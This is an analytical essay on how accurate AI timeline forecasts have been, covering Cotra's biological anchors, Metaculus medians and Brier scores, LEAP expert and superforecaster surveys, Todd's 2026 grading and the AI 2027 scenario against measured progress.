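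Other critics had noticed how much the forecast depended on a few uncertain inputs. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would continue. Alexander thinks this was the wrong input to criticize, but Nostalgebraist had also noted, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and objected that she had used single values rather than ranges for it and for chip prices. Ranges would probably have given more weight to dates around 2030. This was a fault in the method, but Cotra could have fixed it without abandoning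 the method.

Yudkowsky had also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make projections of computing power irrelevant, but Alexander says none has appeared. Some of his readers disagreed, pointing to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the last. They concluded that much of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. Alexander accepts that reasoning models sped up the growth in the length of tasks AI can do, but he considers the effect too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. Another reader defended Cotra, arguing that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it brought perhaps two years of progress that developers can't easily repeat.

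This disagreement is partly about labels. If reasoning counts as algorithmic progress, it fits Cotra's framework. But then the term covers almost any discovery that improves AI, and nobody could have projected such progress from a handful of image classifiers.

Yudkowsky argued for a date before 2050 because either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime. Alexander agrees that he was basically right. But Yudkowsky predicted only that the date would be earlier than 2050, which is much easier to get right than a specific date, and nobody could have used his argument to decide whether to plan for 2028 or 2045. His being right therefore doesn't settle the matter, though some readers think it does because they judge a forecast only by its date.

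*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes a model that keeps Cotra's reliance on effective compute but drops her biological anchors. The model uses measurements of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute automated coding will need. Forecasters can revise that estimate whenever a new AI model comes out, whereas Cotra's anchors gave them no such way to check the compute requirement as AI improved.

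## Have skilled forecasters done better, and which way have they erred?

Metaculus users have forecasting track records, which most of the researchers in Grace's surveys lacked, so Alexander hoped their dates would be more accurate. The easier of the site's two questions about general AI is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which a user named Anthony posted in 2020. According to Alexander, the median forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, and fell sharply again around April 2022. It then barely changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

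Most of the users who explained the 2022 drop pointed to PaLM, a language model Google announced that April. It was no more sophisticated than GPT-3, but Google had trained it with more computing power, and it improved about as much as research on scaling had predicted. One user concluded that Google could now turn money into smarter AI almost automatically. Another admitted the result was predictable but said it still removed uncertainty. TemetNosce, one of the site's top 100 forecasters, replied that the earlier dates had been wildly out of line with the field all along. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, suggested that big announcements mainly prompt people to reconsider their forecasts, and that this rethinking may change the dates more than the news itself does.

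Alexander thought users had overreacted to GPT-3, added years back for no good reason, and then cut them again over papers that confirmed what most people already believed. The second cut is easier to defend than he allowed, because modest evidence can move a median a long way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45 percent chance that scaling keeps working and delivers general AI around 2030, and a 55 percent chance that it stalls and general AI arrives in the 2050s or later. The median is in the 2050s. If PaLM raises the chance that scaling keeps working to 55 percent, the median falls to the early 2030s. This doesn't explain why the date had risen by 15 years before the cut.

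The date then moved later. In July 2023 it was January 2026, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). Metaculus showed December 2026 at the start of 2025, October 2027 that October, and June 2028 by the middle of 2026. On each of these dates the event was two to two and a half years away, which looks like Platt's law with a shorter interval. Later in 2026 the median moved earlier, to September 2027.

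The July 2023 forecast was too early, since January 2026 passed without the question resolving. But the question requires one system to pass every test, and labs have little reason to arrange that. In 2022, TemetNosce worried more about whether anyone would run the tests than about whether an AI could pass them. The miss is therefore weak evidence that users overestimated progress. The forecast for the harder question, which includes programming interviews and a Lego set, has been steadier. Its median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025 and 15 April 2030 in early December 2026, though it moved to November 2030 in between.

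### Metaculus on shorter questions

Forecasts can be properly scored once their questions have closed. *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) uses Brier scores, where lower is better. On AI questions, Laplace's rule scored 0.248, about the same as answering 50 percent every time, and Metaculus scored 0.160. On all questions, the scores were 0.247 and 0.122. Metaculus thus improved on Laplace's rule by 0.088 on AI questions and 0.125 on all questions. Alexander reported these gains as 0.88 and 1.25, which is ten times too large, and a gain of 1.25 is impossible because Brier scores only run from 0 to 1. The mistake doesn't change the ratio between them, and the gain on AI questions is still about 70 percent of the gain on all questions.

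The ratio depends on which Metaculus forecast you use. Grilo's better figures are for the version that gives more weight to users with good records. The plain median of all users scored 0.210 on AI questions and 0.127 overall, so its gain on AI was only about a third as large as its gain overall. More than half of the site's advantage on AI came from the weighting. Even the weighted version did only as well on AI questions as someone who gives a 60 percent chance to everything that happens and a 40 percent chance to everything that doesn't.

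In 2023, Metaculus published its own analysis of 152 AI questions. Its users did better on the 88 that asked for a number or a date than on the yes-or-no questions. Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder than most, and warned that a good overall record on such questions doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of when general AI will arrive.

These scores measure the size of the errors but not their direction. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) found weak evidence that Metaculus users had expected too much progress. They had forecast whether each of 41 developments would happen by a deadline, usually within a few months. Their probabilities implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did.

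Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 questions from a contest with prize money and found no overall bias, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Users underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies. Some of these measures have little to do with AI. For example, the contest asked about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. A different mix of questions would have produced a different overall bias.

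### Forecasts that were too late

Most of those questions closed before ChatGPT appeared or soon after. In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected it to come later than it did. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, and AI experts made smaller ones.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
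|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32%, from Todd, who expected more than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23%, from Todd, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours, from most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion, from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

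Todd graded these forecasts before they fell due, which makes it easier to find the ones that predicted progress too late. But a forecast of 32 percent is already too low when the score has reached 94. A better reason for caution is that the misses share a cause. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. If others did the same, several of the misses in the table come from the same mistake about the trend. Todd thought he might have been too optimistic only about revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, though he still expected the result to fall within his confidence interval.

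AI nearly reached some year-end forecasts within weeks. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that opened on 20 April 2026. The best AI could then complete 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half. The median expert expected that length to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

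Cotra had a similar experience after joining METR. In January 2026 she forecast that by December AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. At the time, the best model could do so only for tasks of about five hours. By early March METR had measured about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. The measurement was rough, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

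The 2022 forecasting tournament whose estimates Hadshar put into Cotra's model had 172 questions, 38 of which had been resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well overall. The experts did better on AI. Longterm Wiki reports that they had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to the AI outcomes that occurred, while superforecasters had given 9.7 percent.

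Superforecasters may have learned from this. In the 2026 LEAP survey, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did.

### Forecasts that were too early

Company leaders were the main exception to Todd's finding. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18, a modest error compared with the superforecasters' errors. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's success in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

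AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher, marking as misses four of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September 2026. The misses included forecasts by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and its pass-or-fail marks don't distinguish a date missed by months from one missed by decades.

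*AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander wrote with Kokotajlo and others in 2025, is the most detailed forecast that predicted faster progress than has occurred. In it, AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened, and estimated that progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. With more data, it raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July, and to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

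The slowest measures included SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems. The scenario had AI scoring 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months after the scenario's leading companies did. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then, according to Todd's figures.

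At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the events it placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But 2027 was its authors' most likely year, not their median, so this delay doesn't mean their forecasts were too early by the same amount. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the authors, gave fully automated coding a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027, 50 percent by January 2030 and 90 percent only by 2070. When a forecast has such a long tail, the most likely year can fall well before the median. At the time of the first grading, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI could therefore progress more slowly than in *AI 2027* and still automate coding before both men's median dates.

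### Whether benchmark errors carry over

The largest errors were in forecasts of benchmarks, and when to expect transformative AI depends heavily on whether forecasts of it share those errors. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030. AI came close to that score, reaching 94 percent, in about one year instead of five. LEAP's experts give 2050 as their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). If they have overestimated the remaining time by the same factor of five, AGI would arrive around 2031. But 2050 may still be right if benchmark scores are unrelated to how well AI can do the rest of human work.

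Applying the whole correction would be a mistake, as with the surveyed researchers' dates. LEAP's definition of AGI requires it to do well in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most jobs, unlike benchmarks, don't consist of well-defined tasks with checkable answers. Prieto's results pointed the same way in 2023, when progress outran forecasts on benchmarks but not on most of his other measures.

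Revenue weakens this objection, because customers pay for AI that helps with their work. In a survey about 2025 that the AI Futures Project cites, forecasters underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, whereas most forecasters had expected 4 percent. These errors are in the same direction as the benchmark errors but much smaller.

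Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. So the errors shrink as forecasts move from AI's test performance to its real-world effects. Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy probably need a smaller correction than forecasts of when it will reach a benchmark score.

AI research may be an exception, because much of it is software work with quick feedback, where AI progress has most often come sooner than forecast. If AI automates that work first, the change would show up in GDP later than in most other measures.

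### Late-2026 forecasts and the 2033 to 2063 range

| Forecast | What it dates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander, June 2023 | AI that can do everything humans can | 2033 to 2063 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026, from Forecasting Research Institute | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
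| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | One system that passes the harder question's tests | April 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |

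The Hassabis forecast comes from The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). LEAP's median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and its experts gave that only an 80 percent chance. Their forecast therefore implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and a 50 percent chance only by the late 2050s. The question also counts AGI as having arrived only when most of the panel agrees that it has.

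The AI Futures Project's forecast is the newest and relies heavily on one estimate from METR. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already brought the project's medians for top-expert AI forward by about a year and a half. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interpreted this as meaning that AI had made progress 1.7 times faster. Three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

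They all now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over its entire human research staff, unless someone deliberately slows development. This large revision resembles the Metaculus drop of April 2022. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

LEAP's dates fall within Alexander's range, while the other newer forecasts fall before it. The earlier dates don't refute him, because almost all of the newer definitions leave out physical work, which his included. But he based the range on rough agreement among his sources, and that agreement no longer exists. If AI replaces a leading lab's researchers in 2027, LEAP's dates will probably look far too late, since its experts gave AGI only a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it comes this century. If it doesn't, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have been too early,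 but perhaps by only a year or two.

AI systems now make forecasts too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that they had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench, a standard forecasting test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters still beat the ten best bots on Metaculus, but by a margin too small to distinguish from luck.

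In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asked how far this success extends beyond ordinary questions. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Like people, they have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but by Todd's account it seems to have solved one in September.
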